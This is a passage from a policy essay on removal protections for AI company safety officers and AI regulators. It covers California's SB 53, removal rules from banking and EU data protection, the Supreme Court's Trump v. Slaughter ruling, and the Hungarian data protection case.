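California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some safety staff at the most advanced AI companies a right to report dangers. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a company from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem.

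Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which almost certainly includes a senior safety officer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping human control.

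LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however much damage it does. An officer who warned that criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals might therefore have no protection under this part of the law. The officer could still report that the company had broken its own published safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs.

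The procedure favours the employee. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could keep an officer in the job, much as one kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. The fine is small. LawAI notes that California's Labor Commissioner can impose at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The employee can also sue for damages.

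SB 53's biggest gap for safety officers is that it protects their reports but not their decisions. If an officer refuses to approve a model because of a biological-weapons risk and explains why in a memo to the chief executive, the memo could be a protected report, because the chief executive has authority over the officer. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held, under the state's older whistleblower law, that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows the information.

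The chief executive could answer that the officer was free to warn about the test but was dismissed for poor judgment in weighing it. A court would have to separate the warning from the judgment, although both are in the same memo, and SB 53 does not prohibit dismissing an officer over a disagreement about risk.

If Korbak's account of the October dismissals is right, OpenAI objected to conversations with an outside evaluator. SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and outside evaluators aren't among them. LawAI adds that the law doesn't protect the evaluators themselves or most contractors either.

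Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). In mid-September Congress was still far from agreeing on AI legislation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported.

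A federal law could also weaken California's. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft in September would also have overridden them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether either approach would displace SB 53's employment provisions depends on the final wording. Even Grassley's bill would protect an officer for disclosing a danger but not for refusing to approve a release.

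### Four removal rules from other fields

Other industries have long employed people whose job is to tell colleagues to stop, even when those colleagues make the company money. Regulators in those industries have tried restricting the reasons for removing such people, requiring a second body's consent, and making the removal public.

**Data protection officers in the European Union.** Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids an organisation from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks. No second body has to consent to a dismissal. The organisation can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, so it can claim that it is reorganising. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, a much stronger deterrent than California's $10,000.

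Germany closes much of the gap: a company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can dismiss that officer only for "just cause", whether or not the reason concerns the officer's work. In *Leistritz* (2022), a company had dismissed its officer after less than six months because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. German courts found that this reorganisation did not count as just cause. The EU's Court of Justice held that a country may give officers this extra protection, as long as the protection doesn't keep in post someone who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly.

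The Court applied the same reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a case about an officer who also chaired his employer's works council, which represents employees. It held that national law must allow removal when an officer has a conflict of interest, for example because another role involves deciding how and why the organisation uses personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court later upheld the officer's removal. Strong protection can therefore still allow removal for incompetence or a conflict of interest. But a data protection officer mainly advises and monitors, so giving the same security to someone who can block a release would be a bigger step.

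**Heads of risk at European banks.** Under Article 76(5) of Directive 2013/36/EU, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. The directive doesn't list grounds for removal, so the directors can approve one because the officer is incompetent or because the officer keeps warning that the bank's most profitable business is too risky. The head of risk has direct access to these directors, so they can hear the officer's side before they decide.

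Under Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 38a-1, an American investment fund can remove its chief compliance officer only if its board approves, including a majority of the directors who are independent of the fund's managers. The rule doesn't require cause. The officer's appointment and pay need the same approval, and the independent directors must meet the officer privately at least once a year. The rule also forbids managers from coercing or misleading the officer.

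Many of these officers work for the investment adviser that manages the fund. The adviser can't take the fund's compliance work away from them without the board's approval, but it may still control the rest of their careers. The rule also relies on directors knowing enough about compliance to recognise a bad reason for removal.

**Chief risk officers under the Basel guidance.** The Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, published *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. It recommends that banks dismiss a chief risk officer, or otherwise change the position, only with the approval of the board or its risk committee. It also recommends that a bank disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with the public authority that supervises it.

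The guidance sets no grounds for removal and isn't binding on its own. A bank can meet the public disclosure part by saying the officer left to pursue new opportunities. The conversation with the supervisor is harder to evade, because the supervisor can check the bank's explanation against the bank's records and ask the departing officer. An American AI company has no equivalent supervisor for its safety decisions.

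### Evidence from banks' risk officers

The main evidence on whether strong risk officers make companies safer comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

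Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had fewer bad loans during it and smaller losses on their shares' worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The study is encouraging for AI companies because it covers rare, severe losses and not just average performance.

But none of the index's components is a rule on removal. A well-paid risk officer might have influence because the chief executive values the work. If so, a for-cause clause would achieve little at a bank whose chief executive doesn't value it. Cautious banks may also both hire senior risk officers and make safer loans. Using the previous year's score helps rule out losses as the cause of the change in risk management, but it can't fully remove the effect of a bank's culture.

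Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. These measures concern shareholders' money more than public safety.

No study of risk officers appears to separate the effect of removal protection from the effects of seniority, pay and reporting line. A researcher could try to do so with data protection officers, because Germany has a stricter rule that allows their removal only for just cause. The study could compare how often officers at the same multinational company formally object to projects in Germany and in EU countries without a just-cause rule. It would still need to account for other differences between the countries, such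 as how strictly their regulators enforce the law.

For now, the banking evidence supports making a safety officer senior and giving them direct access to the board more strongly than it supports any particular removal standard. The case for a removal rule rests more on the models of pandering and the evidence from Pennsylvania's judges.

### A reassignment one month after a blocked release

Suppose a safety officer blocks a model on 1 March over a biological-weapons risk. On 1 April the chief executive moves the officer to a research strategy job with the same pay. The company calls the move part of a reorganisation. The new safety officer approves the model within a week.

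The table shows how each rule would apply if it covered this company.

| Rule | Does it cover the reassignment? | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably, if the new job is a real demotion and a protected report contributed to it | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved the officer anyway |
| EU data protection rule | Yes, if the officer's work was the reason | A reason unrelated to the officer's work |
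| German just-cause rule | Yes, whatever the reason | Just cause, which a reorganisation is not |
| EU bank directive | Yes, for the head of the function | Prior approval from the supervising directors |
| SEC fund rule | Yes, because the officer loses the responsibilities | Board approval, including most independent directors |
| Basel guidance | Yes, as a change to the position | Board or committee approval, public disclosure and a discussion with the supervisor |

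Rules that depend on the company's motive are the hardest to apply. Suppose an ordinary company moves its safety officer about once every three years, so the chance of a move in any given month is about 3%. Suppose also that a company that wants to punish a veto moves the officer within a month 30% of the time. If one company in five wants to punish vetoes, the probability that a move within a month of a veto was a punishment is about 73%. The timing is good evidence against the company, but more than a quarter of such moves would not be punishments. An officer could probably meet SB 53's first test with evidence like this, and a company with planning documents that predate the veto could probably rebut it.

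The consent rules don't require anyone to prove a motive. The chief executive has to explain the reorganisation to directors before it happens, and they can ask why it can't wait until they have examined the blocked model. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust could fill this role, as could the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation. Under the directive and the SEC rule, though, directors who want the model released can consent to the reorganisation.

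None of these rules stops a new officer from lifting the block on the first day. A company could prevent this by keeping the block in force after the old officer leaves, until the independent directors lift it and record their reasons. Replacing the officer would then not be enough to get the model released. This would protect the safety decision better than a large payment to the officer would, and it wouldn't force the company to keep someone it no longer trusted.

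The directors could also treat any transfer, loss of staff or cut in testing budget as a removal if it happens within six months of the officer blocking a release. A company would need some exceptions, because it can't halt all staffing and budget changes every time an officer blocks a release. One reasonable exception would be a transfer that the officer requested in writing after speaking privately with a director.

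### Do protected officers become worse officers?

Companies can fairly object that protection from removal keeps poor safety officers in their jobs, and a chief executive who works with the officer every day will often notice poor work before the directors do.

This objection applies much less to a consent rule than to a for-cause rule, because the directors can agree to remove an officer without proving anything. The value of a consent rule depends on whether the directors can tell a poor officer from an inconvenient one. Suppose that over many years a chief executive wants to remove ten officers, six because they are bad at the job and four because they rightly blocked a release. If the directors approve 90% of the removals of bad officers and 40% of the removals of good ones, 2.4 good officers and 0.6 bad ones keep their jobs on average. If the directors can't tell the difference and approve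 70% of all removals, 1.2 good officers and 1.8 bad ones do.

Directors who must consent to a safety officer's removal need their own technical advice, and the officer should be able to speak to them without the chief executive present. The directors could also let the chief executive immediately suspend an officer's power to approve releases, while keeping in place any blocks the officer has already imposed. This would stop an officer who approves models carelessly, but would not let the chief executive get around a refusal.

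The objection that protection leads companies to appoint weak officers is more serious. The seesaw effect in central bank appointments gives it some support, and the case of HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, shows how a company might end up with a weak officer. About four years before the rescue, HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast, and that the executive who took over had a background in sales and no experience of risk management. HBOS said Moore's job had disappeared in a reorganisation, and an investigation it commissioned from the accountants KPMG did not support his claims.

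Whatever the truth about Moore's dismissal, a rule that covered only removals would not have stopped the bank from choosing an unqualified successor. The SEC's fund rule handles this better because the independent directors approve both appointments and removals. They can also refuse to replace an officer until they know who the successor would be.

An AI company that had to protect a safety officer from removal might reduce the officer's veto to an advisory role, and the chief executive could then ignore the officer without removing them. A bank doesn't have this option because regulators require it to have a risk function, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to approve releases only because Anthropic chose to create the post. A legislature that wanted protected safety officers would have to specify their powers as well as their job security.

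## Removing members of public oversight bodies in the United States

Congress could require AI companies to protect their safety officers from dismissal, but it has much less freedom to protect the federal officials who would regulate those companies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the law that let the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause. The ruling would probably also apply to most federal bodies with the power to give orders to AI companies.

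### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its statute allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. She began a second term in 2024.

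When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Democrats held three of the five seats on the Federal Trade Commission. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left the commission split two to two. In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's grounds for removal. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President, let him remove them.

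Slaughter sued. A district court ordered the government to let her do her job, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order, because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld this statute. The Supreme Court suspended the order anyway and took the case, so she was out of office while the justices considered it.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

*Humphrey's Executor* also began when a President wanted a different FTC. President Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner appointed by President Hoover, to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

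The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. Nine years earlier, in the case about the postmaster, it had held that the President must control the people who carry out the laws. The justices distinguished the FTC from the postmaster by describing the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". In their view, the commission helped Congress by investigating and reporting, helped the courts by advising on remedies, and used none of the President's power. Congress later created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

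Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, called this picture of the FTC "almost fictional". The Court had conceded in 1988 that the FTC's powers were executive, at least to some degree, even in 1935. In 2010 and 2020 it had refused to extend the 1935 precedent to new kinds of agency. The majority overruled that precedent in 2026, keeping only the idea that a body with no executive power need not be under the President's control.

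### The argument from accountability

Roberts's argument starts from the choice in 1787 to have one President rather than a council. A single President can't do all the work of government, so other officials use the President's power on the President's behalf. If the President can't dismiss these officials, voters can't fairly blame the President for what the officials do, and they can't vote the officials out either. Roberts added that independent agencies are insulated from the President but not from politics, and tend to become more obedient to Congress.

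This argument is about who should answer to whom. It doesn't show that officials who can be dismissed make better decisions, and voters have only indirect control over officials who decide on AI safety. Voters choose a President based on the economy, wars and dozens of other matters, so the approval of one AI model would rarely affect an election. The consequences of an approval may also appear years later, and a President in a second term can't run again. Maskin and Tirole's model gives little reason to expect accountability to produce good decisions when the public learns their results so slowly.

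Still, the argument is based on a real problem with independent regulators. If commissioners who could be removed only for cause did their work carefully but approved a model that caused a disaster, no elected official could remove them for it.

### The dissent and its warning about reliance

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. The British Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss officials, so she saw no reason to think that "executive power" included a removal power that the legislature could not restrict. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, while arguing for ratification of the Constitution, that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers.

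The two sides also disagree about 1789, when the first Congress spent days debating how the President could remove the head of the foreign affairs department. Roberts reads the outcome as recognising that removal belongs to the President and that Congress can't limit it. Sotomayor reads it more narrowly, as deciding that the President didn't need the Senate's consent but leaving open whether a law could restrict the grounds for removal. She cites scholars who support a strong presidency but agree with her on this point. Later practice is clearer. In 1887 Congress created a railway commission whose members could be removed only for cause, and Presidents of both parties signed similar laws for well over a century.

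Her argument about reliance is more useful to someone designing an AI regulator. Congress gave these commissions great power because it believed they would be independent. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to copy the protection the Court had approved. Without that protection, other safeguards also stop working. A rule limiting one party to three of five seats has little effect if the President can dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

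Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this worry. He wrote that the commissions' powers to write rules and judge cases still exist, and now the President controls them all. Congress can't easily take them back, because a President could veto the bill. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand to agencies. If other justices follow him, courts could strike down an AI law that told a regulator to prevent "unreasonable risk" without further guidance, regardless of who could dismiss the regulator.

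### What this means for a federal AI regulator

The majority identified three executive powers at the FTC: the power to make rules with the force of law, the power to investigate businesses and decide cases against them, and the power to sue in court and choose which penalties to seek. The majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties." An AI commission would need at least one of these three powers to do much. It might write binding test standards, decide whether to license a model, or take a developer to court for skipping a test.

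A for-cause clause for such a commission would therefore probably fail. Suppose five members vote three to two to halt a model. The President could dismiss two of the three that evening. If three members were enough for a valid vote, those remaining could lift the halt by two votes to one the next morning, without waiting for the Senate to confirm replacements.

If a court struck down the members' protection from removal, the rest of the law would probably survive. In earlier cases the Supreme Court cut out an invalid removal clause and left the agency's powers in place, though it didn't decide that question for the FTC. If Congress preferred having no AI regulator to having one that wasn't independent, it could write the law so that the power to license models would lapse along with the protection. This would prevent the President from gaining control of licensing, but it might leave the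 country with no licensing at all during a dispute over a dangerous model.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is an example from a technical field. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to speed up its licensing decisions. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whom he had first appointed in 2020 and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the President had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. That September another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that he too could be fired any day.

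Since Hanson's dismissal, the remaining commissioners know that the President can dismiss them and wants faster approvals. Going by the models of pandering, this matters most when the evidence about a design is ambiguous. The dismissal doesn't prove that the commission has since approved anything unsafe. Some critics think nuclear licensing was far too slow, and a President elected to build more reactors has a fair claim to influence it.

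Some proposals in Congress don't protect AI regulators from removal. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put a mandatory testing programme for advanced models in the Department of Energy, whose secretary the President can remove at will. The bill would at least make it clear who was responsible. A power to block unsafe models, such as the one a Senate draft proposed in September 2026, would be executive under *Slaughter* whichever body Congress gave it to.

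### Where Congress may still be able to protect officials

The majority said it was deciding only the FTC's case and left several questions open. The safest exception is probably for bodies that advise or investigate without giving orders. The U.S. Supreme Court said Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with powers to gather and supply information.

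A board that tested voluntarily submitted models and published its findings would fit this exception well. A board that could force developers to hand over a model would fit less well, because the majority included the FTC's investigations of businesses among the powers it called executive. Sotomayor also expected the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial disasters, to lose its removal protection. If the law banned releases without the board's approval, the board would no longer be merely advising.

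Congress could put the board in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But such a board could never enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress can also fail to protect its own bodies. In 1995, it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment.

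Another possible exception covers "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of someone the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Court upheld limits on removing such officers in 1886 and 1988, and *Slaughter* doesn't address whether Congress may still impose them. A law could have the Commerce Secretary appoint a chief model evaluator whom only the Secretary could remove, and only for cause. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, so the evaluator could report test results but probably couldn't set the acceptable level of risk.

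Even then the protection would be weak, because the President could dismiss a Secretary who refused to find cause and appoint one who would. The exception may not last either, since the government conceded that its reasoning extends to inferior officers. More junior experts could lose their protection without a court ruling. Gorsuch noted that the administration had moved tens of thousands of government jobs into a category exempt from the usual civil service rules on dismissal.

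The Court also left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges, unlike ordinary federal judges, don't have life tenure. Congress could create a similar court to hear developers' appeals against a halt. That court could have no other duties, because the majority treated the FTC's own adjudication as executive. In 2025 the justices also thought that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly hears appeals from civil servants, probably exercises considerable executive power. An AI court could stop a regulator from blocking a harmless model for bad reasons, but it couldn't halt a dangerous one unless somebody brought a case.

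Finally, some functions have traditionally been outside the President's control. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook* because the justices saw it as the successor to two early national banks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding period for other agencies, but AI safety has no obvious one. The Mint Board of 1792, which checked the quality of coins, was perhaps the nearest thing to an early federal product tester. The majority in *Slaughter* said the President could have removed anyone from that board, including the Chief Justice.

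These openings favour having a board whose members are removable only for cause test models and publish its estimate of the risk, while an official whom the President can dismiss decides whether to allow the release. As with central banks, independence is easier to justify for the assessment than for the decision. The official could ignore the board's findings, but only after the public had seen them.

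### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced AI models for the federal government, largely under voluntary agreements with developers, but it lacks for-cause removal protection. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department.

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and no law fixed its director's term or limited the grounds for removal. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024. Kelly left a year later, soon after the change of President. In June 2025 the new Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. A law allowing the director's removal only for cause wouldn't have prevented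 that shift unless Congress had also written the institute's tasks into law.

The centre is a good candidate for the advisory exception because its testing is voluntary, but its place in the Commerce Department counts against it. Congress would probably have to move it out of the department to give its leader real independence, and the centre would then lose easy access to classified information and to the officials who use its results.

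### Shira Perlmutter and the Copyright Office

A dispute over the head of the Copyright Office shows that it can be hard to tell whether an adviser belongs to the executive branch. The office is part of the Library of Congress. It registers copyrights, and its head, the Register of Copyrights, also advises Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*. Carla Hayden, then the Librarian of Congress, appointed Shira Perlmutter to the post in 2020.

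On 9 May 2025 the office released a report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. It concluded that some commercial training went beyond fair use, the rule that permits certain copying without the owner's consent. The next day, Perlmutter received an email dismissing her.

Many critics concluded that Trump had punished her for the report, which was unwelcome to AI companies. The timing is suspicious, but Trump may have wanted control of the Library in any case. According to SCOTUSblog, he fired Hayden on 8 May, the day before the report came out. He later named Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as acting Librarian.

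Perlmutter's claim depends on who holds the power to remove her, not on a for-cause clause. Her lawyers argue in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction* (2026) that only the Librarian of Congress can remove her and that Blanche wasn't lawfully the acting Librarian. The government replies that she exercises executive power because she decides copyright applications, issues regulations and oversees royalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025).

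In September 2025 an appeals court restored Perlmutter to office while her case continues, calling the circumstances "genuinely extraordinary" (IPWatchdog, *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump*, 2025). On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined in two sentences to suspend that order, leaving open whether the President can remove Library officials (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). By October the administration was again asking the appeals court to let it remove her during the appeal, arguing that the ruling in Lisa Cook's favour didn't entitle Perlmutter to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

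Perlmutter has kept her job this long partly because her office is in an unusual place and Trump chose an unusual way to remove her. An AI adviser couldn't count on either. To protect such an adviser, Congress should avoid giving the adviser's office any power to register, license or regulate, because the government's case against Perlmutter rests on her office having those powers. Congress should also specify who fills in when the adviser's superior leaves.

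### Substitutes for removal protection

Congress can also accept the President's power to dismiss an AI regulator's members but make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do this, including quorum rules, supermajority votes, Senate confirmation and procedural duties. All of them can slow the regulator down, and some can stop it from acting.

A quorum rule sets how many members must be present for a vote to count. If an AI commission needed four of its five members, a President who dismissed two of them would leave it unable to act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The effect depends on whether developers need the commission's approval before they can release a model. If they do, the commission can't approve any releases without a quorum, so the President and the companies have a strong reason to fill the seats. But if developers can release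 a model unless the commission stops them, the President can easily prevent it from intervening by dismissing two members.

A supermajority rule can make approval depend on support from the other party. If a five-seat body needs four votes to approve something and the President's party holds three seats, at least one vote must come from the minority. The law would have to set the requirement at four votes rather than a share of the members in office, or the President could lower the number needed by dismissing members.

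The drawback is that good models become harder to approve, as well as bad ones. Suppose each member judges a model correctly 70% of the time, and members' mistakes are unrelated.

| Votes needed to approve, out of five | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 97% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |

Requiring four votes instead of three to release a model stops most of the dangerous models that would otherwise have got through, but it also blocks nearly half of the harmless ones. In practice, members read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the rule would stop fewer dangerous models than the table shows. Requiring four votes to halt a model would instead help a President who wanted fast releases, because the same members would then stop only 53% of the dangerous models.

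The Senate must confirm a dismissed member's successor but has no vote on the dismissal. This can deter a President from firing a cautious member if the Senate would reject a more lenient replacement. But a Senate controlled by the President's party may confirm whomever the President picks, and a hostile Senate may leave seats vacant for years, which can worsen the quorum problem. If a body sits inside a department and has a single head, the President can often install an acting head until the Senate confirms a successor.

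Procedural duties protect a decision more than the person who made it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a federal agency's decision if the agency hasn't reasonably explained it. Congress could require an AI commission to publish its test results and answer the main evidence against its conclusion before lifting a halt. New members could still lift the halt, but they would need a better reason than that the President wanted it lifted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of this kind.

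The same duties would be dangerous if they also applied to the original halt, because a developer could release the model while the commission was writing up its reasons. A law could let the commission halt a release at once and require a slower process to lift the halt. The developer of a harmless model would lose money during the halt, possibly a lot if a competitor launched first. A deadline for deciding whether to continue the halt, such as 60 days, would limit that loss.

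Congress could go further and ban by statute any model that fails a particular test, so that a more compliant official couldn't waive the ban. This would also address Gorsuch's objection to broad delegations. But tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and Congress may take years to amend a law.

### Notice, reasons and the inspectors general

Congress has sometimes let the President remove an official for any reason, provided the President first explains why. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, have this protection. A 2022 amendment to the law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' written notice before removing one, with detailed reasons specific to the case.

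On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. He had not given Congress the required notice or reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She refused to reinstate the officials. If she had, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and removed them again 30 days later.

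Notice helped Lisa Cook more because she also had for-cause protection, so a chance to answer the charges might change the result. An inspector general can be removed for any reason and so has no charge to disprove. For such officials, notice is valuable mainly because it gives Congress and the press time to react, and that time was already lost when Reyes ruled.

A notice rule for an AI regulator would need a better remedy. The law could make a dismissal without notice void, so the President would gain nothing by skipping the notice. As with a company's safety officer, it could also keep the official's halts in force during the notice period while suspending their power to approve models.

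The courts might not accept even a requirement that the President wait a month and give reasons before removing an official. Under the postmaster case of 1926, Congress can't make the President wait for the Senate's consent. A month's wait with reasons is a much smaller burden, since the President can always remove the official in the end, but *Slaughter* doesn't settle whether Congress may impose it for officials with executive power.

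### State AI bodies

The federal Constitution doesn't require states to divide power the way the federal government does, so *Slaughter* doesn't stop a state from protecting an AI regulator from removal at will. The limits come from the state's own constitution, and many state constitutions split executive power among several elected officials.

California's SB 53 divides oversight of AI developers between two offices whose heads have different protection from removal. Developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor can dismiss at will. The Attorney General, who enforces the law in court, is elected separately, so a governor who disliked a lawsuit against an AI company couldn't dismiss the person who brought it. But an elected prosecutor may have reason to pander to voters, as Pennsylvania's judges did before their elections.

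The California Privacy Protection Agency, which has written rules on automated decisions, has a five-member board whose members each serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The governor appoints two members, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Because no single appointer can dismiss a majority, the board has some collective independence even though no individual member is protected. This works less well when the same party holds all of the appointing offices, as the Democrats now do in California.

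California also gives members of its Public Utilities Commission much stronger protection. The governor appoints them to six-year terms but can't remove them. Only the legislature can, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. An AI commission with the same rule could block a model that the governor wanted released. But it would be very hard to remove a commissioner who was merely bad at judging evidence, because two-thirds of each house would have to agree that this was incompetence.

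The state constitution protects the utilities commissioners, but an ordinary law creating an AI commission would have to survive in court. The California Coastal Commission suggests how to write such a law. Legislative leaders appointed most of its voting members and could once dismiss them at will. In 2002 an appeals court held that this gave the legislature too much control over an executive body. The legislature then gave its appointees fixed four-year terms, and the California Supreme Court upheld the revised arrangement in 2005. Security of tenure therefore helped the commission survive, even though it was the legal defect in *Slaughter*.

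New York's arrangement is closer to the federal one. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides for an AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. The governor appoints the department's superintendent with the state senate's consent. New York's constitution lets the governor remove department heads "in a manner to be prescribed by law", which appears to leave the legislature room to require notice, reasons or perhaps cause. The office's head would rank below the superintendent, and the legislature could restrict that person's removal without limiting the governor's control of the whole department.

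## Removing members of public oversight bodies in Europe and international organisations

Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect most federal regulators from dismissal, but European Union law requires every member state to protect its data protection authorities. These authorities have already acted against AI products. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

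The Italian government could not lawfully have dismissed the authority's members for that order. Article 53(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the job, mainly qualifications, experience and skills. Inefficiency, which is part of the American formula, is not a ground for dismissal. Under the same rule, a member of the AI oversight board in the earlier example who approved a model without opening the required evaluation might be guilty of serious misconduct, but one who read everything and judged it badly probably could not be dismissed.

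The GDPR sets the grounds for dismissal and a minimum term of four years, but leaves most of the removal standard to national law. Each country decides whether its parliament, government, head of state or an independent body appoints the members. It also decides who can dismiss them and by what procedure.

### How Hungary replaced its data protection supervisor

Before the GDPR, a 1995 directive required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" but had no rule on dismissal. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that requirement in the case of an official whose post the government had abolished.

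The Hungarian parliament elected András Jóri as data protection supervisor to a six-year term in September 2008. It could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on a few grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a false declaration of assets or failure to do the job for more than 90 days. The Fidesz party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats in 2010, so they had the votes to remove Jóri but still needed one of these grounds.

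Jóri, Hungary's data protection supervisor, investigated the government's controversial uses of personal data, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*. A new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. A new authority replaced the supervisor, and a transitional provision ended Jóri's term 33 months early. Hungary's President appointed Attila Péterfalvi, whom the prime minister had proposed, to lead the new authority for nine years.

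Hungary argued that independence meant freedom from instructions while doing the job, not a right to keep it. It also said that countries could choose how to organise their regulators, and that Jóri had opposed the new model and did not want to lead it.

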